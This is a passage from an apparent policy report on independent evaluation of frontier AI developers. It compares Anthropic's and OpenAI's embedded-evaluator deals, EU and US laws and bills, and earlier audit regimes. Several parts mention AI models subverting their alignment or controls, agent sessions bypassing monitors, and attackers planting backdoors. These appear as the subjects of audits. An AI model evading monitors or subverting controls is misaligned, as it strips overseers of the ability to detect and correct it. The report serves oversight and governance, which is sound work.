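AAL-4 is meant to address both weaknesses. The auditor verifies continuously, so the developer cannot tidy up before a visit, and gathers evidence in ways that should hold up even if the developer is trying to mislead it. AAL-2 and AAL-3 lie between, and readers have to rely less on the developer's word at each higher level. Even a perfect AAL-4 audit would check only a particular claim or standard, so the invented company could pass one without improving its weak monitor.

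More access does not automatically justify a higher level of assurance. Companies can mislead their own employees, so an evaluator with an employee's access and no independent means of checking can be deceived too. Six days of even the fullest access would cover only those six days. A narrow question may need little access. The hypothetical company promised to review serious flags within 24 hours, and an auditor could test that with the monitor's log and the times at which reviewers opened each flag, provided nobody had edited either.

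For the larger questions, AVERI holds that a credible audit depends on deep access to non-public information, which is difficult to give securely. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot of one method of doing this, which AVERI had run by late August. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site is in one respect safer than testing from outside. A remote evaluator needs login credentials that travel over the internet, and an attacker who stole credentials for deep access might copy the weights, strip out safety controls or plant a backdoor. On site, the company can issue its own laptops, log what evaluators open, check what they take away, and cut off access at once.

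### The September pledges

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026). As a first step, Amodei proposed that each leading company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and he promised that Anthropic would do so whether or not others followed. The evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend) both during training and in finished models. Amodei wrote that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company did what it claimed (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He also thought that permanent evaluators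 would make voluntary agreements between companies work better, because each company could verify that the others were complying.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X that independent evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

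Amodei's version is a broad verification mandate with no end date. Both men left "employee-like" undefined, but the term needs a definition because few employees of a large company can see everything. Charnock and colleagues propose a workable one, in which evaluators have the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, and get anything else they request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing.

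Publication was harder to settle. Before either company announced terms, Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak. On 14 October METR published a proposal asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any limits on access and any redactions (information removed from a report at the developer's request).

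### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools and systems broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. That is close to the definition Charnock and colleagues propose. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Without that encouragement, many employees would hesitate to talk freely to outsiders. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station permanently inside the largest banks.

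METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's prior approval, though Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction and describe the kind of material removed, without revealing the material.

Press accounts differ on how customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture are treated. CNA's first report and the UA.News summary describe these as grounds for redaction, while CNA's later report says METR cannot see them at all. METR could still base conclusions on material it had to leave out of its reports, but if it could not read the material, it would be unable to reach some conclusions. It might need details of the architecture to judge whether a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to follow. The most candid account of an incident could be one that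 the company's lawyers commissioned, which could make it privileged. Without customer data, METR would also have trouble judging how well Anthropic spots dangerous use by its customers, though that matters less for the internal risks on which METR concentrates.

Anthropic is developing the METR arrangement into a three-tier system. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. Those in the third tier have similar publication rights and employee-like access. In October, METR was the only evaluator in the third tier.

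SecureBio is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. Anthropic said it would consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights after this review. Anthropic's work with Faculty is to cover model evaluations, adversarial testing (attempts to make a model misbehave) and checks on whether models behave as intended. Anthropic was also talking to other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

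The tiers tie the right to publish without approval to broader access, though the two could be granted separately. SecureBio reviews one chapter and sees fewer secrets than METR, so a veto over its text protects less confidential information. The veto also protects Anthropic against unwelcome findings. Anthropic may simply want experience with an evaluator before it gives up its right of approval, but while it keeps that right, readers of a first-tier report cannot know whether it would have allowed a harsher one.

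### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, the first phase of what it called embedded assessments. It said assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on the evaluation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessment of its safety controls.

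**Apollo Research** has the most detailed published terms. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months and examine whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. The team will assess the four claims Apollo set out in October, adapted to OpenAI: that training did not reward subversion, that strong testing does not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For this work, Apollo gets relevant code and datasets, training-run results with the available reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints.

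Apollo has deep access, within limits on which models, claims and periods it may examine. OpenAI may withhold information that is technically infeasible to share or that raises security or intellectual property concerns, but it agreed not to withhold information merely because it was unfavourable. Apollo may speak to staff on a list that OpenAI approves, and it can suggest additions. If an employee not on the list approaches the team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation.

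Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and detectability. OpenAI can ask for the redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but again not because the finding is unfavourable. An unusual rule bars Apollo from publishing a claim on an interviewee's word alone. If an engineer on the approved list says that a monitor was switched off for a week during training, Apollo must find independent proof, such as a gap in the monitor's log, or get OpenAI to confirm the fact in a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it still cannot report what the engineer said. The rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes, but it also means that a fault that left no trace in the records Apollo may see will become public only if OpenAI confirms it.

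**METR** is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (a stage of training in which the developer rewards a model for good results), including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints from the run, read transcripts of the model's behaviour in training and testing, and see the monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments, but only within that run and within "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" that OpenAI did not specify. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that this is less expansive than METR's October proposal, which called for a broad survey of misalignment and, ideally, access to code and infrastructure like that of an employee studying similar questions. METR will also assess OpenAI's monitors if the two sides agree on the scope.

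**Transluce** will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main stage of training. It will have access to selected public and unreleased models, the tests and their results, documents from OpenAI's safety cases (its structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use), and researchers who can provide context. Mowshowitz points out that Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. OpenAI said the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so the public will not see Transluce's results for some of these models unless OpenAI releases the models. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a follow-on of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.

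**Goodfire** works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will use the company's own software to monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. Goodfire will report to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns as the work progresses. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down.

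The table sets these agreements beside the two at Anthropic whose terms are clearest.

| Evaluator and host | Question | Access | Duration | Audience | Right to publish | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Are its models, safety practices and risk management sound? | Employee-like, for six people; three sensitive categories restricted | Ongoing | Public | Without approval; narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Verification, broad |
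| SecureBio at Anthropic | Does the chemical and biological chapter of the risk report hold up? | Narrow, first tier | One review | Anthropic; public if approved | Needs approval | Verification, narrow |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Do four claims about subversion hold? | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and approved staff | Four months | Public | Two reports; redactions may cover evidence; limits on using interviews | Verification |
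| METR at OpenAI | What misbehaviour occurred in one large training run? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records for that run | Not stated | OpenAI; public reporting expected | Not stated | Facilitating |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Are the alignment tests good enough? | Selected models, tests, results, documents and approved staff | Six weeks; about eight more planned | OpenAI; public in part | Nothing on internal-only models | Verification, without a fixed standard |
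| Goodfire at OpenAI | What is going wrong in training, and how can OpenAI fix it? | "Deep access" to models and systems | Not stated | Mainly OpenAI's researchers | Will publish some findings | Improvement |

Classifying some of these roles takes judgement. METR's work at OpenAI counts as facilitating because it starts from an open question and will produce facts about one run, but those facts could well contradict OpenAI's account of how well its monitors work. Goodfire's role counts as improvement because its findings go straight to the people who can change the training. The published terms don't provide for Goodfire to report later whether they did, so outsiders would lack the follow-up they need to judge the improvement.

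### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

Within a day, critics objected that this was not what Altman had promised. Von Arx told the public radio reporters that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None had access to Slack, the messaging system staff use to discuss their work. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, complained that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors would investigate and had set different terms for each.

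Mowshowitz quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed and who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. All three also saw the announcement as a retreat from Altman's commitment, and said the structure made it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company, and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The stated reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. Mowshowitz argues that the dismissals, justified or not, may make remaining staff, including those on the approved list, warier of talking to assessors.

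OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learned. A spokesperson said that assessors could ask to speak to people who were not on the list, and that there was a process for getting company statements about things the assessors had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models most important for assessing "key, relevant and timely safety claims". In its announcement, OpenAI said it had drawn up the protocols with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality.

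The critics are right that the terms don't match the September pledge, because short engagements with approved staff and selected models are not employee-like access. The lack of industry standards explains little, since Anthropic had offered METR much wider terms a month earlier without any. Security is a better reason for some of the limits. It justifies keeping assessors away from secrets that their questions don't require, and company laptops and logging would reduce the remaining risk. It is less clear why security requires a list of approved staff, when the company could restrict what assessors publish instead. Charnock and colleagues describe another reason developers in general may have for limiting access, which is that a court can compel an evaluator to hand over its records. A court ordered the bank Capital One, for example, to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. OpenAI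 did not cite this reason, but California sued the company in the same week over the Hugging Face incident and others.

The narrow scopes harm the individual assessments less than the programme as a whole. Apollo has four defined claims to assess, with six people and four months, and it can query checkpoints and read the rewards from training. It may well reach firmer conclusions about subversion than METR could in a few weeks of broader but less thorough work at Anthropic. Nathan Calvin, another critic of the terms, called the agreements reasonable collaborations if they were a first step. But an evaluator confined to agreed models and periods cannot discover that the real problem lies elsewhere, and making such discoveries is much of the reason for embedding evaluators in a company.

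The agreements also leave out the task that Amodei put first, checking whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo's claims are about how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice, METR's work is about one training run, Transluce's is about the quality of tests, and Goodfire's is about debugging. An outsider could do this work well and still not know whether OpenAI had kept a promise in its Preparedness Framework, such as testing a model for a dangerous ability before staff began to use it. To check, an evaluator would need the list of promises, dated records of who tested and approved what, and permission to question the people who made the decisions. Transluce's planned follow-on in 2027 comes closest, because OpenAI intends to tell it how test results inform decisions to release a model.

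## What laws and public commitments require of outside evaluation

The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI are private contracts, and the parties can narrow them or let them lapse. A law can remove that freedom only if it creates a clear duty, defines what counts as meeting it and punishes failure. The main laws in force in December 2026 only partly meet these conditions. American states make developers disclose how they use outside evaluators, and Europe expects developers to use them, with exceptions. The most detailed American rules are in bills that Congress has not passed.

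### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. Since 2 August 2025 these companies have had to test such models, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. The Act does not specify whether company staff or outsiders do the testing. NPR describes the Act as recommending outside evaluators rather than requiring them.

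The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, details how companies can comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories can cite the Code as evidence that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show regulators another adequate way of complying.

Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. A company may skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one whose risks it has already assessed. It may also skip it if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code also gives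 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, which is five times as long as SecureBio had with Astra.

The exception for safer models is reasonable for a minor update, but the developer makes the comparison itself. The search exception is easier to check, because a public call is visible and regulators can ask who replied. However, the developer still decides who is qualified, in a field of a few dozen organisations.

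The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, and models already on the market on 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access through an API or to source code. It can also make a company restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these penalties are for breaching the Act, and following the Code is only one way to comply with it. If a developer skipped an outside evaluation, the Commission would have to show that the developer's testing as a whole fell short of the law.

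### Disclosure laws in American states

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a safety framework that covers its use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When it releases a new model, it must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 does not require developers to hire outside evaluators. A stronger predecessor, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

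SB 53 makes voluntary promises enforceable. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A company that promises outside testing before every major release therefore takes on a legal duty. Promising testing "when available and feasible", as OpenAI did in 2025, creates very little obligation, so cautious legal departments have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

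New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the same model. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three states' laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise describes an emerging consensus around published frameworks.

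California has since gone further, enacting a string of AI safety laws in the autumn of 2026, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Newsom's government then recommended putting every major AI company under ongoing oversight by independent evaluators and giving the state power to shut down a model in an emergency. The legislature returns on 7 December to consider these recommendations, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to pursue them.

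### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) reproduces the accord's wording.

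Under the accord, the outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so a monitor that met a weak specification would pass. The board committee has a broader task because it must ensure that any problems reported to it get fixed, but the accord gives the auditor no way to check that the committee does this.

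Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but it did not explain how companies should conduct the outside reviews, Reuters reported. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and leaves the companies to work out standards among themselves. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who runs the assessment company Schellman, asks who audits the auditors. She has a commercial interest in the answer, since her company sells accredited AI assurance, but the accord does leave the question unanswered. Apollo's four-month study of subversion at OpenAI and a one-week review by a friendly consultant could both satisfy the accord.

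According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House's SI Force later told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. A deadline makes it easier to see which developers have not hired an auditor, but it does not improve the audits.

The administration has put more pressure on developers through a separate, less public process. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary government access to new models for up to 30 days, and explicitly created no licensing or approval requirement. That month the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Hashim and colleagues regard the administration's current approach as, in effect, a requirement for approval before release. Outsiders could not tell what a model had to do to pass these reviews, and in September Americans for Responsible Innovation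 (2026) and a broad coalition of other groups asked the president to publish the framework for them.

### The bills before Congress

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, has the most detailed rules on outside evaluation. It would create two kinds of check, depending on the developer's size.

A "large" developer is one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. It would have to hire a third party every year to audit whether it had complied with its own safety framework. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would get access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, though the developer could ban copying and require review at its own offices. Within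 30 days, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the government. About five companies would fall into this tier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework and practices were adequate. The bill defines adequate as keeping catastrophic risk low enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it, and a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. At the invented company with the weak monitor, the annual auditor would report the two broken promises. The verifier would have to decide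 whether prompt human review of 17 harmful sessions in 100 was enough, given what the model could do.

The verifier would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain in writing how it would carry out the recommended corrections, and the verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the response was adequate. A developer that refused access, failed to reply or misled the government in its follow-up report could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. Under the July text, a developer would face no direct penalty for rejecting a recommendation. However, the new regulator would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and much of the verifier's influence would depend on those rules.

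Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Defying such an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office.

Trahan has been rewriting the bill. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on third-party audits and other subjects, but her 19 November outline would preserve state laws that protect people more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The outline also adds audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy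 Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Two newer proposals rely more on the government. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require official approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others. Most of its measures would start after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call these two the strongest bills to date and the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

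Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but need no licence, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the outcome. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft has the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion as the FRONTIER Act, and the same 72-hour reporting rule. The two differ mainly over who can stop a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to do so, and no other agency could act. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the draft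 would also override some state laws on outside evaluation. Anthropic has said it will reword that part. On 30 November Amodei published a broader outline for legislation, which includes embedded evaluators with employee-like access, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Duty concerning outside evaluators | What backs it |
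|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Signatories use them for each systemic risk, with two exceptions | Fines up to 3% of turnover; restriction or withdrawal of a model |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclose how the company uses them | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Disclose how the company uses them | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
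| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Work with an auditor or evaluator | No stated penalty |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill; July text, since revised | Annual audit; licensed verifier for the largest developers | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Government evaluation | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Power to block models; liability for harm |
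| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced | Periodic evaluation by registered evaluators | Court order halting a model |

Third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates in September, according to Representative Sam Liccardo (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of Congress in January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Bills that fail to pass before the new Congress begins will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

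### Licensing the evaluators

Anyone can now call themselves an AI evaluator, and a developer can hire them. Under the FRONTIER Act's licensing scheme, an applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it would check that developers had fixed the faults it found. The regulator would have to find that the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. It would revoke the licence if the verifier abandoned its plan, lost its independence, failed to keep up with the technology or passed a model that turned out to be too dangerous. The last ground would not apply if the verifier had identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer had failed to make. Accreditation, which Brundage and colleagues propose, could be less restrictive, since the law need not bar evaluators who lack it.

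Supporters of licensing think it would let the government hold evaluators to account without writing test methods into law. Fathom (2026), which developed the idea, wants licensed verifiers to compete and improve their methods, while the regulator removes those whose work fails scrutiny. Unlike the accord or simple registration, licensing also makes it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient evaluator.

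Opponents worry about a shortage of verifiers. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, published pseudonymously by amuse on X, describes an imaginary bridge inspectorate in which only three firms qualify and every appointment takes nine months, so the queue has the effect of a ban. The FRONTIER Act's duty to retain a verifier would begin a year after the regulator licensed the first one with capacity to take on work, when five companies might be competing for that one verifier. The bill would let licensees subcontract, so a small specialist such as SecureBio could work under a larger organisation. But a strict independence test would exclude some of the people best able to do the job. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the companies.

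A shortage of verifiers would also weaken the scheme's main sanction, the loss of a licence. The bill shields licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, so a merely careless verifier would risk little else. If only two verifiers served five developers, the regulator would hesitate to revoke either licence. The revocation rule could also encourage verifiers to issue long lists of recommendations, since a warning on file is part of their defence.

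Some critics would rather have the government evaluate models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with only about five leading developers, official assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. Representative Josh Gottheimer says that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a model, but developers could release it if the agency missed its deadline. The government would need capacity too, since an understaffed agency would let models through by default. The case for licensing private evaluators is stronger for continuous checks of a company's practices, which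 need many people over a long time, than for tests that draw on classified knowledge of weapons.

### New York City's hiring-software law

Governments have already imposed audit duties on technology firms, but the results differ from what the laws seemed to promise. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to commission an independent bias audit before they use software that scores or ranks job candidates. The audit, which must be less than a year old, compares how often the tool favours applicants of different sexes and ethnic groups. The employer must publish a summary and notify candidates.

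For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required audits and notices. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, which New York City's rules define narrowly. An employer can conclude that it needs no audit if it gives the software's score no more weight than other criteria and does not let the score overrule a human decision. It does not have to disclose this conclusion, so outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignored the law.

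Enforcement did little to resolve the doubt. The city relied on complaints and received two between July 2023 and June 2025, according to a December 2025 review by the state comptroller. Candidates are unlikely to complain about software they do not know exists. City officials had surveyed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

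The law also doesn't require employers to act on the audits they publish. An employer whose tool selected 20% of women and 40% of men would have to publish a ratio of 0.5 but could keep using the tool under this law, though other laws forbid discrimination. Because publishing a bad ratio might attract a lawsuit, an employer with poor results had good reason to decide that the law did not apply. Developers could avoid an AI audit duty in the same way if it depended on their own view of whether their models were dangerous. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem by using thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, which leave much less room for interpretation.

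### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has a clearer scope. The Commission designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers nearly all of the platform's duties under the act, from handling illegal content to assessing risks to elections and children. Because the Commission publishes the list, a platform cannot quietly exempt itself. Unlike in New York, the audits took place, and the large platforms began publishing their first reports in late 2024.

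The audit reports are harder to learn from. One negative conclusion on any obligation makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that failed one minor duty gets the same overall opinion as one that failed ten. Several of the largest platforms received negative opinions in the first round, but this was less damning than it sounds. Vague duties, such as taking "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, had few agreed benchmarks, and the platforms supplied the auditors with their own. Auditors could easily check whether a complaint form existed, but had much less basis for judging whether a recommendation algorithm harmed teenagers. Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which left some of the most disputed questions unanswered.

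Within a month of receiving an auditor's recommendations, a platform must report what it has done or justify doing something else, and it later publishes that reply. The public can therefore see some of the repairs, mostly to procedures and documents. The Commission, not the auditor, can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. That decision concluded an investigation opened two years earlier, before any platform had published an audit, so the case is good evidence that regulators can act but not that the audits prompted them to.

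### Facebook's privacy assessments

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, had greater power over Facebook. In 2012 it settled charges that the company had deceived users about privacy, and the settlement required an outside assessment of Facebook's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers as assessor, which had to certify that the company's controls were working well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of privacy.

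The firm's assessment for the two years to February 2017 found that Facebook's privacy controls were working. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed the data of millions of users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The order required an assessment of whether Facebook's privacy programme worked, but Facebook had designed both the programme and its controls. An assessor could test those controls and find them working without asking whether they would stop an app from harvesting the data of its users' friends.

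The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 and rewrote the terms of its outside privacy assessments. The new assessor had to do its own fact-finding, sampling and testing, and could not rely primarily on what managers told it. The agency gained the power to approve or remove the assessor, which also reported every quarter to a new privacy committee of the board. This time the assessor found numerous gaps. In May 2023 the FTC cited their breadth and significance when it proposed tighter restrictions on the company, by then called Meta. Meta fought the proposal in court.

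The wording alone does not explain the difference between the two sets of findings, because the second assessor arrived after a scandal and a record fine, when everyone expected trouble. But the new terms removed two causes of the earlier failure, reliance on management's account and a certificate that the company's own controls could satisfy. The White House accord repeats the second, since "operating as intended" also tests a company against its own design, and it has no rule against relying on management's word.

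## What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator's independence depends partly on who selects it, which is what the FTC changed when it took the power to approve or remove Facebook's privacy assessor. It also depends on at least five other things: who pays the evaluator, who grants it access, who controls the text of its report, what other business it does with the developer, and where its staff worked before and may work next. An evaluator can be independent of the developer in some of these ways and dependent on it in others.

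Suppose an evaluator finds that 3,000 of a company's 10,000 weekly agent sessions bypass the monitor, and the company's managers want to keep this quiet. If they select the evaluator, they can choose a more lenient one next year. If they pay it, they can let the contract lapse. If they control its access to models, they can withhold the next one. If they control the text of the report, they can remove the figure as a trade secret. If the evaluator's parent company sells them consulting, they can take that business elsewhere. And if the lead tester hopes to work for them, the tester may soften the finding without being asked.

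### A paid evaluator, an unpaid one and a government institute

Payment attracts the most suspicion. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor must also ask whether it will stop getting work after an unfavourable report. An evaluator can have this worry even under a generous contract. If a developer pays a fixed fee in advance and gives the evaluator the full right to publish, it can't block the report or recover the money, but it can hire someone else next time, which is one of the few ways it has left to respond. A three-year contract would protect the evaluator better than a one-year contract with the same publication rights, at least until the third year.

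An evaluator that takes no fees can be as dependent as one that does. METR takes none, but according to NPR it disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR uses the products free for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR could remove this part of its dependence by paying for the products, but it would still need access to unreleased models, which only a handful of companies have. An accounting firm that loses a client, by contrast, can look for another among thousands. A nonprofit that believes its work may prevent a disaster could easily value access more than a commercial firm values a fee.

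Working unpaid does not guarantee an evaluator control of the text. According to Tom's Guide, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final version.

Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, so an offended developer cannot cut its budget. But the institute can test unreleased models only when developers invite it, and in 2026 it also needed the US government's consent. TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* reports that, about a month after the White House accord, the Trump administration lifted a block on giving the institute early access to American models. A government may also want AI companies to invest in its country, which gives its institute a reason to be tactful with them even if they pay it no fees. An institute with a legal right to demand access, like the European Commission's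 under the AI Act, would not need invitations.

### METR's first Frontier Risk Report

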